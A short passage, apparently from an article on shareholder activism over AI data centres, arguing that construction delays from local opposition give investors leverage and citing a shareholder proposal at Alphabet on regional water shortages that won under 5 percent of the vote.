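Delay may be a better argument for such investors, because leaving a finished site idle for a year costs its owner far more than quieter fans would. Even shareholders who only want faster construction have reason to ask whether a company is provoking avoidable opposition. Inspire Investing used a similar argument at Alphabet, asking the company to assess regional water shortages that could delay its data centres, according to PRI's *Report on water usage and AI development at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The proposal won less than 5 percent of the vote, even when Class B votes are excluded.
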